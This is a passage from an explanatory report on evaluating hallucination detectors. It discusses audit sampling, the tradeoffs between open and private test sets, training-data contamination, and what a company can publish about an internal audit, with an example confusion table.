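The procedure would suit a company well as a way to improve labels. Employees could compare two written arguments about a claim without sharing data outside the company, and hidden tests would measure how reliable the employees are. They may not need to settle every dispute. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round, the final accuracy was 89.5%, almost the same as when all of them were audited. When only a quarter were audited, it was 76.2%.

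### Open and private test sets

Norman and colleagues argue that hallucination benchmarks should be open, with public questions, code and scores. Buyers could then verify a vendor's claims, and research groups could share the cost of experts. Expert answers are expensive, but many teams can use the same ones, and they stay useful until the science or the law changes. Norman and colleagues also want developers to have tests they can repeat privately instead of practicing on a public leaderboard. They cite a team in a 2015 image-recognition contest that submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined.

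They also argue, based on a small case study, that experts must help to design a benchmark from the start. A political consultant and a physician answered 64 questions between them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions. An automatic system gave every answer 12 scores, including a total hallucination score. On the medical questions, the physician scored considerably worse than the language model, mainly because his answers contained more factual claims and cited nothing. With one expert per field, the study can't establish how common this problem is, but it does show that a metric can penalise the way a doctor normally writes. It could penalise a company's own experts in the same way.

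The argument for private test sets is that models can train on anything public. Lynx had trained on four of the six datasets in the Cleanlab comparison, and Sardana could exclude Lynx only because Patronus AI had disclosed this. A generator that has seen the test questions will also make fewer mistakes on them than in real use. Company documents are less exposed to both problems because they were never on the web.

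Keeping test data private has drawbacks. Sardana found the labelling errors in HaluBench because he could read the data, and similar errors in a private set might go unnoticed for years. Repeated use also makes the answers less secret. The 2015 contest kept its test answers hidden, but every score revealed a little about them, so making 200 submissions was an advantage. Others also have to trust whoever holds a private set, which is difficult if the holder sells a detector.

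A sensible compromise is to publish the labelling rules, the code and a practice set, while an independent body keeps the scored set private. That body could limit submissions, replace some questions every year, and publish the retired ones so that others can check the labels.

### What a company can publish without its data

A company can describe a test in enough detail to be useful without releasing the answers. OpenAI did part of this when it published the share of ChatGPT responses with a major factual error but not the conversations. The next table shows what a fuller release might contain, using the earlier example of a 10,000-answer audit.

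| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Audit size | 200 of 1,000 flagged answers and 200 of 9,000 unflagged ones, chosen at random |
| Confusion table | Flagged: 120 hallucinations, 80 sound. Unflagged: 4 hallucinations, 196 sound |
| Estimated prevalence | 7.8% (roughly 6% to 11%) |
| Precision | 60% (53% to 67%) |
| Sensitivity | 77% (about 57% to 92%) |
| Labelling rule | Any claim that the contract does not support is a hallucination; refusals are left out and counted separately |
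| Labellers | Two contract managers, with their kappa before discussion |
| Systems | Exact versions of the generator and detector, prompts, settings and dates |

The raw counts are the most important part. With them and the totals, a reader can recalculate every percentage, work out the precision at a different prevalence, and see that the sensitivity is based on four missed hallucinations. A reader can do none of this if told only that the detector is "94% accurate". The labelling rule is the next most important part, since changing the definition of a hallucination can change the results more than changing the detector. The company can illustrate the rule with invented examples.

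Published counts can reveal confidential information if the groups are small. If a row covers three answers about one named client, two of them wrong, readers learn something about that client. Merging small groups before publication avoids this.

The company should also run the same detector, with the same settings, on a public dataset and publish that result in full. Others can then check that the company set up the detector properly, and the difference between the two results shows how far off the public result is as an estimate of performance on the company's documents.

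The company can guard against publishing only good news by committing before the test to release the results, and by listing every detector it tried. An outside auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, relabel a random sample of the answers on the company's premises, and publish only how often the new labels matched the old ones.
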